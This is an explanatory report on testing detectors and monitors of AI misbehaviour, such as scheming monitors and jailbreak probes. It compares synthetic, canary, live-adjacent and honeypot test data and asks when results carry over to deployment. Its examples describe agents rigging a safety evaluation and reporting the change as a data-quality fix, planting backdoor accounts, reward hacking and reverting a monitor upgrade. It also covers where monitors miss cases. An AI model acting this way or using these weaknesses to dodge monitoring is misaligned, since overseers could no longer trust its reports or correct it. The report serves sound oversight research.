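# Testing detectors of AI misbehaviour and attack on synthetic, canary, live-adjacent and honeypot data, and whether the results transfer

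## Detectors, the four kinds of test data, and what transfer means

A detector of AI misbehaviour is a method that scores a prompt, a response or a whole transcript for a specified bad behaviour. The behaviour may be the model's own, such as deceiving its operators or sabotaging a task, or a user's, such as asking for help with a cyberattack. Companies run detectors over their models' traffic to block requests, alert human reviewers or search old logs. Before they rely on a detector, they want to know how many bad cases it will catch and how often it will raise a false alarm. Confirmed cases from real use are rare, so developers usually measure both on other data: transcripts they wrote or staged, known bad cases they planted in real traffic, logs they reviewed afterwards, or records of models they gave a chance to misbehave. It is hard to know whether a result on such data also holds for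 real use.

### What a detector does and how to score it

Detectors differ mostly in what they take as input. A probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to recognise cyber-offensive requests to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The model computes its activations anyway, so a probe adds very little computation. A prompted language model reads text instead. In *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents*, Storf, Barton-Cooper and colleagues (2026) looked for scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that an AI system's developers do not share. They gave a language model an AI agent's transcript, with the private reasoning removed, and asked for a suspicion score from 1 to 10. A detector can also be a trained text classifier or a plain rule, such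 as an alert whenever an agent edits a log file.

A detector that returns a score needs a threshold above which it flags a case. Kramár and colleagues chose theirs by minimising a weighted average of error rates on validation data. They gave a weight of 50 to false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 to missed attacks and 2 to false alarms on harmless questions about security. The threshold therefore depends on a judgement about how serious each kind of error is, as well as on measured error rates, and a team that weighted the errors differently would choose another one.

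Suppose a test set holds 100 transcripts with the bad behaviour and 100 without it, and the detector gives these results at its threshold:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour present (positives) | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Behaviour absent (negatives) | 1 | 99 | 100 |

Recall is the share of positives that the detector flags, here 90 of 100, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of negatives that it flags, here 1%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are positives, here 90 of 91, or 98.9%. Recall and the false positive rate are each calculated from a single row of the table, but precision is calculated from a column that includes both positives and negatives, so it changes when the ratio of positives to negatives changes.

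Lowering the threshold catches more bad cases and raises more false alarms. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC, sums up that whole trade-off in one number: the probability that a randomly drawn positive scores above a randomly drawn negative. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. (A prompted model that answers only yes or no has one recall and one false positive rate, and no curve.)

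AUROC is convenient for comparing detectors because it needs no threshold and doesn't depend on the ratio of positives to negatives. However, it can hide how a detector performs at the threshold operators use. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) evaluated detectors that use a model's internals to spot jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safety training. For some families of attack, the AUROC was at least 0.85, yet the detector caught fewer than 20% of the attacks at a threshold set for 5% false positives. This can happen when attacks score above most harmless prompts but below the highest-scoring 5% of them, which makes AUROC high but recall at that threshold close to zero.

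### Why prevalence matters

Now let the same detector read 1,000,000 transcripts from real use, 100 of which contain the bad behaviour. It flags 90 of the 100. It also flags 1% of the other 999,900, which makes 9,999 false alerts. A reviewer who opens every alert finds a bad case in 0.9% of them, against 98.9% on the balanced test set, although recall and the false positive rate are exactly what they were. Only the prevalence, the share of positives among all cases, has changed. With prevalence p, recall r and false positive rate f,

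precision = (p × r) / (p × r + (1 − p) × f).

When p is tiny, the result depends mostly on f. For half of the alerts to be true at a prevalence of 1 in 10,000, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.009%, or one false alarm per 11,000 or so harmless transcripts. A test set with 100 negatives is too small to measure a rate that low.

The argument comes from computer security. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a small installation that produces 1,000,000 audit records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which leaves traces in ten records, so that 2 records in 100,000 belong to an intrusion. Even a system that caught every intrusion would need a false alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. With a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of its alarms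 would be real. Axelsson acknowledged that these inputs were assumptions, but the conclusion holds even if they change considerably. For example, at the false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, cutting the detection rate from 100% to 70% only lowers the share of real alarms from 66% to 58%.

Axelsson's longer version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), also considers the people who have to answer the alarms. Axelsson found no experiments on security staff, but studies of process control, in places such as power stations and paper mills, suggested that most operators have lost faith in a device by the time half of its alarms are false. In the 1999 paper, Axelsson also questioned the test data behind the low false alarm rates reported in a 1998 evaluation. The developers had earlier had access to training data very similar to the evaluation data, so the evaluation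 was a weak test of how the systems would perform on unfamiliar traffic.

The same arithmetic applies to detectors of AI misbehaviour. Storf and colleagues expect scheming to be rare and conclude that the false positive rate determines whether a monitor is usable. Their data sets are nonetheless half positive and half negative. This balance does not distort their main metric, partial AUROC, which covers only low false positive rates, but precision measured on such a set would be a poor estimate of precision in deployment.

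A false positive rate also depends on the unit being scored, such as a single command or a whole transcript. The transcripts in HackBench, a benchmark from *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), show AI agents doing machine-learning research and have a median of 264 commands. A detector that wrongly flagged 1% of commands, with independent errors, would raise at least one false alarm in about 93% of harmless transcripts of that length, giving a reviewer far more to check than a detector that wrongly flagged 1% of transcripts.

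### Four kinds of test data

Researchers have no standard way to classify test data for detectors. The working definitions below sort cases by where the context, the bad act and the label come from.

| Kind of data | Source of the context | Who performs the bad act | How the tester knows the label | Where the negatives come from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | Testers write or stage it | A writer, or a model under instruction | From the instruction, or from a check that the act took place | Testers write or stage them too, leaving out the bad act |
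| Canary | A real stream or system | The tester, who plants a known bad case; or whoever uses a planted token | From the mark on the planted item | The real cases around the planted items, which the tester presumes harmless |
| Live-adjacent | Real use, which the tester logs or replays outside live operation | A real user or a model, with no planting by the tester | From later review by people or by a grader model | Real cases in which the review found nothing |
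| Honeypot | A situation that the tester builds to offer an opportunity | The subject, by its own choice | From a check or review of what the subject did | Runs in which the subject left the opportunity alone |

In all four rows, a label can be correct under the tester's own rule and still fail to identify the behaviour of interest, because researchers disagree about what counts as deception.

Papers differ in how they use the term "synthetic". Storf and colleagues reserve it for transcripts in which a language model invents both the agent's actions and the tool outputs. They call a second set "semi-realistic" because its agents run real code in sandboxes. These agents misbehave because they are given a hidden instruction to do so, and an automatic check confirms each act of sabotage. Testers staged the situation and the misbehaviour in both sets, so both are synthetic by the definitions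 above, though the second is more realistic.

"Canary" has two common senses. It can mean a known bad case that testers slip into a detector's input stream to see whether the detector flags it. It can also mean a token that no honest party has reason to use, such as a fake patient record in a hospital database. If the record turns up elsewhere, the owner knows that someone took it, and if each copy of the database contains a different fake, the owner can tell which copy leaked. A token of this kind is itself a detector, and its alerts may supply labelled cases for testing other detectors.

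"Honeypot" is also ambiguous. In computer security, it is a decoy system that lures attackers so that defenders can detect and study them. Google DeepMind's post *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* (2026) uses the word in AI safety to mean a realistic opportunity for a misaligned model to further its own goals, one that an aligned model doing its task would have no reason to take. Security honeypots attract unknown outsiders, whereas the subject of an AI safety honeypot is a known model that the tester has put there.

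A single test often uses more than one kind of data. Kramár and colleagues took attack prompts from security experts, and many of their negatives from real user traffic with personal information removed. Their recall on those attacks is therefore a synthetic-data result, while much of their false positive rate on ordinary prompts comes from live-adjacent data. An AUROC computed across such a mixture could partly reflect differences between text written for the test and real user text that are unrelated to harm. It is safer to name the kind of data separately for the positives and the negatives.

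### Three hard cases

Li and colleagues built most of HackBench by editing reward hacking into real transcripts of agents that had done their research tasks honestly. Reward hacking means raising the measured score without doing the intended work. A language model inserted the hacking commands, altered the later terminal outputs that those commands would have affected, and left the rest alone. Two other models audited each result, and people settled the cases where the auditors disagreed.

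The transcripts come from real agent runs, but the researchers ran the agents on benchmark tasks for this purpose, so the 128 edited transcripts are synthetic. The same edit would produce canary data if it were made in a transcript from a company's working coding agent and mixed in with that agent's other traffic. The difference is whether the context came from real use. Some of the long prompts of Kramár and colleagues surround an attack with real open-source code, but they are still synthetic because no user sent them.

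HackBench also contains 41 unedited transcripts in which the agents hacked. A model picked out candidate transcripts and people audited them. These 41 transcripts are closest to honeypot data because the agents chose to hack in a staged setting, although most of the tasks' designers meant to measure research skill and created the opportunity to hack by accident.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, sampled real ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message and had an unreleased model write the next reply. The data are live-adjacent rather than synthetic, even though no user received the replies, because real users supplied the context and nobody told the model to misbehave or set up an opportunity for it to do so.

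The method still differs from deployment in two ways: it regenerates only one turn, so users never react to the new model, and it may not reproduce the state of the tools that the original conversation relied on. The labels come from a grader model that judges only the final reply, so Williams and colleagues describe their rates as outputs of a fixed measuring procedure that may be imperfect. Testing a new detector against those labels partly measures its agreement with the grader.

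A file of fake passwords in a working code repository fits the definitions of both a canary token and a honeypot, because it is a marked item in a real system and it offers an opportunity to misbehave. Its classification depends on the purpose of the activity around it. If engineers and AI agents do their ordinary work around the file while the owner waits to see whether anyone uses a password, the file is a canary token. If a tester gives a particular model a task in that repository to see whether it takes the passwords, the record of the run is honeypot data, even though the repository is real.

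Honeypot data do not need a decoy, because the tester can instead choose a task that gives a misaligned model an opportunity to misbehave. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* describes evaluations that use real internal codebases with no inserted vulnerabilities. In one task, the model under test reviews a series of code changes, including an upgrade to the model used to detect scheming. A misaligned reviewer could look for an excuse to revert the upgrade.

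### What "it transfers" can mean

A developer who says a detector's result transfers from one kind of data to another may be making any of three claims. Each claim needs different evidence, and one can be true when another is false.

The claim about level is that the detector has the same recall and false positive rate on the new data, if necessary with a new threshold. Anyone who wants to state how many bad cases the detector will miss needs this claim. Checking it requires labelled positives of the new kind, which are usually missing.

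The threshold claim is that the old cut-off still gives acceptable error rates. This can fail even when the level holds. If every case in the new data scores two points higher than its counterpart in the old, the detector separates good from bad as well as before, but the old threshold produces many more false alarms. *Beyond AUROC* reports a failure of this sort. A threshold set for 5% false positives on curated prompts gave between 11.6% and 27.2% on prompts from real users, depending on the model under test. The calibration set had only 200 prompts, so some drift was likely. However, calibrating on equally small samples of the real prompts gave lower false positive rates, which suggests that the kind of prompt was the cause. Such failures are fairly easy to find, because when bad cases are very rare, the share of all real traffic that a detector flags is close to its false positive rate.

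The claim about ranking is that the better detector on the old data is also the better one on the new. It is enough for choosing between detectors. In the following invented example, each threshold gives 1% false positives on the data in question:

| Detector | Recall on staged transcripts | Recall on real traffic |
|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 60% |
| B | 85% | 45% |
| C | 70% | 20% |

The ranking transfers perfectly, so a team that used the staged transcripts to choose detector A chose well. But the level does not transfer, and if the team promised that A would miss 5 bad cases in 100, it was wrong by a factor of eight.

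Rankings of detectors can also fail to transfer, even when the kind of data stays the same. Kramár and colleagues compared a prompted Gemini 2.5 Pro with an attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each part of a prompt. On short attack prompts, the probe missed 10.0% and Gemini missed 16.0%. On attacks inside very long prompts full of code, the probe missed 87.9% and Gemini missed 13.4%. Neither flagged more than 0.3% of ordinary traffic at either length, so a difference in strictness does not explain the reversal.

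The ranking of detectors can also depend on the metric. In *Telling FIBS* (2026), a study of probes for sabotage and deception, the best probe on each agent clearly beat a prompted Kimi K3 model at a 1% false positive rate. On the agent with the widest gap, the probe flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps after misbehaviour began. Probes and prompted monitors were closer when measured by AUROC on SHADE-Arena, a collection of staged sabotage tasks, where the probes led on two of the three largest models. A claim that a ranking transfers therefore needs to specify the metric. For rare behaviour, recall at a low false positive rate is the metric that matters to the people reading the alerts.

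## Synthetic data: many labelled cases, limited by what their makers imagined

Synthetic data let a developer test a detector before anyone has seen a real case of the behaviour it looks for. The developer can make thousands of cases, choose how many are bad, and know which ones, because the instructions for those cases included the bad act. But every case begins with someone's description of misbehaviour, so the data cover little that this person did not think of.

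### From a written specification to a labelled transcript

A typical pipeline has a written specification, a generator model that turns it into cases, and a filter that discards faulty cases. Storf and colleagues built two such pipelines for testing monitors that look for scheming. Under their specification, an AI system is scheming only if it both pursues misaligned goals and deceives people about its actions and intentions. They excluded cases on which reasonable judges might disagree. Each pipeline supplied 1,000 transcripts, half with scheming and half without.

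The STRIDE pipeline draws on lists of 77 settings, 376 user tasks and 73 misaligned objectives. For each scenario, Gemini 2.5 Pro writes an entire transcript in one response, including the outputs of the agent's tools. Claude Sonnet 4 then judges whether the transcript could have come from a real sandbox, and Gemini revises it until the realism score reaches 7 out of 10, which usually takes three or four rounds. In early versions, Claude judged the misbehaviour itself to be unrealistic and Gemini removed it, which would have left harmless transcripts labelled as scheming. Storf and colleagues fixed this by telling the models to ignore the misaligned actions when they assessed and improved realism.

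The Gloom pipeline uses two copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5. One plays the agent, and the other plays the computer environment and invents an output for each command. In the positive cases, the agent has a secret instruction to misbehave while doing its main task. Testers can also tell a harmless agent to be clumsy or make honest mistakes, so that a monitor cannot succeed just by flagging poor work. Gloom transcripts have a median length of about 21,800 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), compared with 4,500 for STRIDE, and their misbehaviour more often spans several steps.

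In one STRIDE transcript, a user asks an agent to evaluate two models on a set of 1,250 safety questions. The agent finds 58 repeated entries and keeps the easier-rated version of each question, which makes the models look safer than they are. It reports the change as an improvement in data quality. Someone who saw only these actions might think the agent was careless, but the tester knows the transcript is a positive example because Gemini was instructed to make the agent rig the test.

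### Why the filter needs to know more than the detector

A generator sometimes fails to include the bad act, so a second model usually checks each transcript before it enters the test set. If that model is similar to the detector, the check can inflate the detector's measured recall. Suppose 1,000 transcripts all contain scheming and the detector recognises it in 800. The second model, reading the same text, will probably miss the scheming in many of the other 200 and discard them as faulty. If it discards all 200, the detector catches every remaining case, and the tester reports 100% recall instead of 80%.

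Storf and colleagues reduced this problem by giving the filter the generator's plan for the misbehaviour. The filter then only has to confirm that the transcript carries out the plan, which is much easier than working out the plan from the transcript. In the invented example, a filter that kept 190 of the 200 hard cases would bring the measured recall to 800 out of 990, or 81%.

The data and the detector are still partly linked, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 served as the agent, the environment and the judge in Gloom and was also one of the three monitor models. If its representation of scheming is narrow, that could shape both the cases and the scores.

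Another STRIDE filter removes transcripts about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics, because these can make a monitor refuse to answer. This is convenient for comparing prompts, but a monitor could also refuse when it encounters these topics in deployment, and the filtered set cannot be used to estimate how often that would happen.

### A test in working sandboxes

Storf and colleagues tested whether the synthetic transcripts were useful by choosing monitors on them and then scoring those monitors on 7,500 transcripts from ControlArena, an open-source collection of environments in which agents run real code. Five environments supplied 1,500 transcripts each. The tasks included command-line work, cloud configuration, banking, office work, and changes to the code that runs or evaluates a model. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were each the agent in a third of the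 transcripts. In the positive cases, the agent also had a hidden side task, such as adding a backdoor account, and a program checked afterwards whether the agent had completed it.

Their metric was partial AUROC. If R(f) is the detector's recall at false positive rate f, then

partial AUROC = (1 / 0.20) × ∫ R(f) df, for f from 0 to 0.20.

This score is the average recall over false positive rates from 0 to 20%. A perfect detector scores 1. A detector that guesses at random has recall equal to its false positive rate, so it scores 0.1.

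The window still includes false positive rates too high for operators to use, since a rate of 20% would flag one in five harmless transcripts. A detector can also score well while performing poorly at the lowest false positive rates. For example, a detector that caught nothing at false positive rates below 1% and 91% of cases at every higher rate would score about 0.86.

The first round of selection was simple. Storf and colleagues combined 15 prompts, 12 of them written by language models, with three monitor models and picked the best combination on each synthetic set. The monitor chosen on Gloom scored 0.853 in the sandboxes, and the one chosen on STRIDE scored 0.866. (An appendix gives slightly higher scores, 0.863 and 0.889, for the prompts that they recommend pairing with Claude Sonnet 4.5.)

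The ranking of prompts partly transferred to the sandboxes. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the monitor, the prompts that were worst, median and best on STRIDE kept that order in the sandboxes. The prompt that did best on Gloom did slightly worse in the sandboxes than the median one, though the error bars overlapped. The synthetic transcripts were therefore useful for identifying weak prompts, but less reliable for choosing among good ones.

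Tuning a one-line prompt on the synthetic transcripts improved the sandbox score, whether by human editing or automatic rewriting. Tuning a prompt that had already won the first selection mostly left the score unchanged or lowered it, although human editing on STRIDE produced a statistically significant gain. Storf and colleagues interpret the general pattern as overfitting to quirks of the synthetic transcripts. They also noticed that adding an instruction to fix one kind of error tended to create errors elsewhere, because a prompt changes how the monitor assesses every transcript.

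The ceiling may exist because invented transcripts differ too much from sandbox ones. Storf and colleagues tested this by tuning a monitor on 1,000 separate ControlArena transcripts. It scored 0.81 (95% confidence interval 0.79 to 0.83), no better than the monitors chosen on synthetic data. This suggests that the mismatch does not fully explain the ceiling and that prompted monitors may have limits of their own. The evidence is modest, because the sandbox-tuned monitor had only one round of human editing and its tuning data came from only some of the five environments.

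A smaller trial with the open-source model Kimi K2.6 showed a similar pattern. Choosing the best of the 15 prompts raised partial AUROC by 0.19 over an untuned monitor, and neither further prompt work nor training the model on the synthetic transcripts improved it significantly further. Scores varied widely between environments, however. With the best of the 15 prompts, the monitor scored 0.99 on two of them but only 0.78 on SHADE-Arena and 0.75 on RogueEval, where the agent works on code for running or evaluating a model. The SHADE-Arena figure is probably too high, because the trial dropped the 45% of its transcripts that were too long for the set-up. An automatically rewritten prompt did better than the selected one on SHADE-Arena (0.83) and worse on RogueEval (0.66), so even within the sandboxes, which prompt did better depended on the environment.

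### How far the sandbox result reaches

These results support the claim that a developer with no real examples can get a usable signal of scheming from transcripts invented by a language model, at least for instructed scheming of the kind the specification describes. The sandbox agents ran real code, so the monitors were not just recognising the style of invented tool outputs.

It is much harder to infer how many real schemers the monitors would catch. The sandbox agents were instructed to misbehave, so the experiment tested transfer from one kind of synthetic data to a more realistic kind. Storf and colleagues acknowledge that scheming in production may look different. They also checked by hand that every side task fitted the definition used for the training transcripts. This made the comparison fair, but the test could not show how the monitors handle misbehaviour outside that definition.

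Some of the cues that helped the monitors may also depend on the instruction. Successful monitors often noticed that an agent's commands did not match what it told the user, and a real schemer might well produce that mismatch too. They also sometimes noticed code comments about keeping a change subtle. An agent that has just been ordered to be covert may be more likely to write such a comment than one that acquired its goal another way. Nobody can tell from these transcripts how much of the score depends on such cues.

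The choice of positives adds another uncertainty. Storf and colleagues dropped about 49% of the runs in which the agent had a side task, because the agent did not complete it. They did this reasonably, since they could not reliably distinguish an agent that tried and failed from one that ignored the instruction. But a company would also want to know about failed attempts, and the test does not measure recall on them. Failed attempts might be easier to detect than successful sabotage because they are clumsier, or harder because they leave less evidence, so the reported scores could be too high or too low for attempts in general.

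The test also does not establish a usable false alarm rate. Half of the 7,500 transcripts are harmless, and a monitor that raised no false alarms on those 3,750 could still have a true false positive rate of up to about 0.08%, at 95% confidence. That is roughly nine times the rate needed for half of the alerts to be true at a prevalence of 1 in 10,000. Partial AUROC also needs no threshold, so the scores do not show whether a cut-off chosen on STRIDE or Gloom would produce the same number of alerts in the sandboxes, let alone on a company's traffic.

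### When the "real" data also came from a laboratory

Network security researchers have a longer record of training detectors on generated data, and some report almost no loss in performance on real traffic. In *Forensic-Oriented Intrusion Detection Using Synthetic Network Traffic Data and Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Vela and Pellicer (2026) wanted a method for investigators who are not allowed to train a model on original evidence. They fitted a generator to existing traffic records, trained a detector on the generated records, and tested it on the existing ones. They measured performance with macro F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for malicious and benign traffic, where F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

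| Data set | Trained on original records | Trained on generated records | Trained on a mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| CICIDS2017 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| UNSW-NB15 | 0.98 | 0.52 | 0.98 |
| Kitsune | 0.96 | 0.24 | 0.96 |

The study's headline result, the near-equal scores on CICIDS2017, comes from staged traffic, although Vela and Pellicer describe the data set as real traffic. The Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity, which made the data set, reports in *Intrusion detection evaluation dataset (CIC-IDS2017)* that it generated the benign traffic with a system that imitated the behaviour of 25 users. The institute also ran the attacks against its own test network, on a published timetable over one working week in July 2017. An independent catalogue entry, *cic ids2017*, lists the benign activity as synthetic.

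*Network Intrusion Datasets* (2025), a survey, would call such traffic emulated, because real packets crossed a network but only to simulate behaviour. It reserves "synthetic" for records that involved no network activity. This report calls both synthetic. The CICIDS2017 result therefore shows that a generator can reproduce staged traffic well enough to train a detector for more of the same kind, but it provides little evidence about traffic from a working organisation.

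Even that result did not hold on the other two data sets. On UNSW-NB15, the detector trained on generated records caught 20% of the attacks, and only 16% of its alerts were correct. On Kitsune, it caught every attack by flagging almost everything. *Flow Exporter Impact on Intelligent Intrusion Detection Systems* (2024) reports that UNSW-NB15 itself came from a traffic simulator that ran for 31 hours, so the detector failed there when moved from one kind of laboratory data to another.

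Vela and Pellicer attribute the failures to the number of features describing each connection and suggest a minimum of about 30 numeric ones. But UNSW-NB15 has 45 features by their count and still failed, and three data sets are too few to establish a minimum.

A similar study has another problem with its labels. In *Generative AI for Encrypted Traffic Analysis*, Patel, Garg and Cherukuri (2026) report 93.1% accuracy for a detector trained on generated records and 99.8% for one trained on the originals, which combined CICIDS2017 with other traffic. An anomaly-detection algorithm assigned the labels and was set to mark 10% of the records as anomalous. If the test records kept that proportion, a program that called everything normal would have been 90% accurate. Patel and colleagues also found that the detector trained on generated records did worse on anomalies, which are what a security team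 wants to find, than on normal traffic.

### The DARPA evaluations and the burden of proof

Whether staged traffic can stand in for real traffic has been a question since at least 1998 and 1999, when MIT's Lincoln Laboratory compared intrusion detectors for DARPA, the US defence research agency. The laboratory generated both the attacks and the background traffic, partly to protect privacy. Axelsson questioned the test data from the 1998 round. *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems* (McHugh, 2000) examined how the laboratory had made the data.

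False alarms come from background traffic, so the evaluators needed to show that detectors raised about as many on the generated traffic as on real traffic. McHugh found no such check in the public record. The evaluators claimed their traffic resembled that of Air Force bases but published few of the statistics behind the claim.

Real internet traffic also contains many harmless oddities, such as malformed packets and sudden floods caused by badly written software, and McHugh saw no sign that the evaluators had considered including them. A detector that treats anything unusual as an attack would perform much better on test traffic without these oddities than on a working network. *On generating network traffic datasets with synthetic attacks for intrusion detection* (2019) listed "unrealistic cleanness" among the defects that researchers should look for in generated traffic.

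The mix of attacks was also artificial. The 1998 data contained 114 attempts by ordinary users to gain administrator rights but only 64 probes, in which an attacker just scans for weaknesses. McHugh noted that probes were by far the most common kind of attack in practice. The overall detection rate depends on this mix, so a detector that caught rare attacks well but probes poorly would have scored better in the evaluation than in the field. The attacks were also concentrated on a few machines, so a developer could have cut false alarms by ignoring the others, though McHugh did not accuse anyone of doing so.

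McHugh accepted that experiments often need artificial conditions, but the article's central argument is that experimenters must show that those conditions did not affect the outcome, for instance through a pilot study. The same applies to tests of AI monitors. Synthetic transcripts of harmless agent work may lack the abandoned attempts, contradictory requests and broken tools of ordinary work, so a developer should compare the monitor's scores on them with its scores on real transcripts before reporting a false positive rate from them.

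### Which questions synthetic data can answer

Synthetic data are well suited to checking whether a detector covers a list of specified behaviours, because they give developers control that live traffic rarely offers. Each case comes with its specification, so a developer can calculate recall separately for behaviours such as data theft and tampering with safety tests, and can make more cases of any behaviour that has too few. STRIDE also records which messages contain the misbehaviour, so a developer can check whether a monitor flagged the transcript for the right reason.

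Synthetic transcripts also make good regression tests, which check that a change hasn't broken something that worked before. A developer who edits a monitor's prompt or replaces its underlying model can run the same transcripts again, and any difference in the results must come from that change or from random variation in the monitor's answers. Storf and colleagues found that this variation was small compared with the differences between monitors.

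The sandbox results also justify using synthetic data to eliminate weak detectors. A detector that misses blatant sabotage in a staged transcript is unlikely to catch concealed sabotage in deployment. But keeping only the top scorer would be unwise, because small differences in score among the best detectors did not reliably hold in the sandboxes.

A detector's recall on known cases can greatly overstate its recall on behaviour that nobody specified. Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, trained four intrusion detectors on a corrected version of CICIDS2017 and set each threshold for 1% false positives. When the training data included all six attack families, every detector caught at least 99.9% of the test attacks. Zaro then removed one family at a time from training and tested the detectors on the missing family. Average recall fell to 76% for the best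 detector and 23% for the worst. This gap could hardly have been predicted from recall on known families, where all four detectors were within a tenth of a percentage point of each other.

The held-out families came from the same staged network as the rest, so the experiment changed only the kind of attack. A new kind of attack on an unfamiliar network could be even harder to detect. Developers also can't expect to solve this problem by listing every possible attack in advance. *Network Intrusion Datasets* cites an estimate that public data sets cover only 33% of known attacks, even after decades of collecting them. Researchers have spent far less time cataloguing the ways an AI agent might deceive its operators.

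Developers can still use Zaro's method to estimate roughly how well a monitor detects new kinds of misbehaviour. They leave one category out of the monitor's training or prompt selection and then test on it. The estimate will probably be optimistic, because the people who specified the other categories also specified this one, and the same generator produced its transcripts.

Testing on synthetic data cannot reveal how often a detector will raise false alarms in real traffic, because the harmless cases are invented too. Generating another million of them would make the measured false positive rate more precise, but it would still be the rate on synthetic cases.

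## Canary data: known cases planted in a real stream

A developer can test how a detector handles real traffic by hiding staged bad cases in it. For example, a company might slip 60 staged transcripts of sabotage into a month of its coding agents' logs and count how many its monitor flags. The company knows the right answer for each planted case, and the surrounding logs contain all the mess of ordinary work. Staff who don't know about the test also handle the alerts as they would any others. However, hiding the staged cases among real ones doesn't make the staged cases any more realistic.

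### Planted cases and canary tokens

Testers know how many cases they planted, so they can measure recall by counting how many the detector catches. With a canary token, such as a fake password, they have to wait for someone else to use it before there is a positive to detect. *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries* (Raz, Putrevu and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent version of the canary token, an identifier hidden in a document's text so that a participating AI service can recognise the document when someone uploads it and block it before a model reads it.

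A token alert is strong evidence that the document reached the service. In the tests by Raz and colleagues, the identifier check raised no false alarms. But a match doesn't identify the uploader, which could be malware sorting stolen files or an employee who wanted a summary. The system is meant to catch both.

Owners can conclude very little from an untouched token. Perhaps nobody misbehaved, or perhaps an intruder took something else. An AI agent that falsified its test results would have had no use for a planted password. Nobody knows how many bad actors left the token untouched, so tokens cannot be used to measure recall on misconduct in general.

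Planted credentials can supply a few real positives for testing another detector. If ten sessions used a fake password and a transcript monitor flagged six of them, the monitor's recall on those sessions is 60%. Its recall on other misconduct may well be lower, because people and models that use bait could be less careful than those that leave it alone.

### How many planted cases are enough

If a detector misses a share m of cases like the planted ones, the probability that it catches all n of them is (1 − m)ⁿ. A tester who sees no misses can rule out, with 95% confidence, any m that makes this probability less than 5%. The upper limit on the miss rate is therefore

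m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n when n is large.

| Planted cases, all caught | Upper limit on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

A single miss among the 60 would raise the limit from 4.9% to about 7.7%.

The calculation assumes that the planted cases are independent random draws from the population the claim is about. Sixty rewordings of one attack are closer to one independent case than to 60. If the 60 cases are ten examples each of six behaviours, the upper limit on the miss rate for any one behaviour is 26%, even though the detector caught all 60.

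The limit also applies only to cases like those planted. Catching every planted case of data theft puts no limit on the miss rate for tampering with safety tests. Zaro's intrusion detectors did far worse on attack families left out of their training, and planting more attacks from the familiar families would not have revealed that drop.

### Estimating how many real cases the detector missed

Software engineers have tried to use planted errors to estimate how many natural ones remain. QATestLab's *Estimation of Number of Errors. Mills Model. Part I* dates the proposal to 1972 and credits Harlan Mills of IBM. The tester inserts known errors into a program, has it tested as usual, and assumes testing found the same share of natural errors as of inserted ones.

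Suppose a company plants 50 bad transcripts in its traffic. Its monitor flags 40 of them, along with 20 natural cases that reviewers confirm. Recall on planted cases is 80%. If natural cases are equally easy to detect, the 20 are 80% of the total, so there were 25 and the monitor missed 5. If natural cases are only half as easy to detect, the 20 are 40% of the total, so there were 50 and the monitor missed 30. In general,

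natural cases in total = natural cases caught / (k × recall on planted cases),

where k is the recall on natural cases divided by the recall on planted ones.

| k | Natural cases in total | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 30 |
| 0.25 | 100 | 80 |

The counts are the same in every row, so the company can't use them to choose between the rows. GeeksforGeeks' *Mills' Error Seeding Model* states that the standard method assumes inserted and natural errors are equally likely to be detected. Duran and Wiorkowski (1981), in *Capture-Recapture Sampling for Estimating Software Error Content*, showed how to calculate correct confidence limits for such estimates, but these limits cover uncertainty from sampling, not from the choice of k. Here, the detector caught 40 of the 50 planted cases, which puts its recall on planted cases between about 66% and 90% after allowing for sampling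 error. If k is 1 and the 20 natural catches are taken as given, there are between 22 and 30 natural cases. Changing k from 1 to 0.25 raises the estimate from 25 to 100.

For AI misbehaviour, k is probably below 1, because the people who write the planted cases often expect the same kinds of misbehaviour as the people who built the monitor, and a real offender may be trying to hide. But k could exceed 1 if real offenders are clumsier than the testers expected.

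Cook, writing about a related estimate called the Lincoln index, says its most questionable assumption is that all errors are equally hard to find, but notes that this may hold for errors of one kind. This suggests planting several kinds of misbehaviour and estimating each separately. That would help when most natural cases are of an easy kind or a hard kind, but it can't produce an estimate for a kind that nobody planted.

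### Fake weapons in real luggage

Airports have planted fake threats in live baggage screening for more than two decades. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) reported that the US Federal Aviation Administration was introducing threat image projection (TIP) in the hope of making baggage screeners more diligent. The software inserts a prerecorded image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray of a passenger's bag, usually for 1% to 4% of bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and learns at once whether the software inserted it. If it did, the screener inspects the bag again without the fake item; otherwise, staff search the bag.

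The main measure is the hit rate, which is recall on the inserted items. In the European Union, screeners whose hit rate is too low must take extra training. A screener who rejected every bag would have a perfect hit rate, so the false alarm rate matters too. Most studies of TIP lack one because the software only counts how many real bags screeners reject in total, and many of those bags are rejected for oversized liquids or a laptop that should have been taken out, rather than a suspected weapon.

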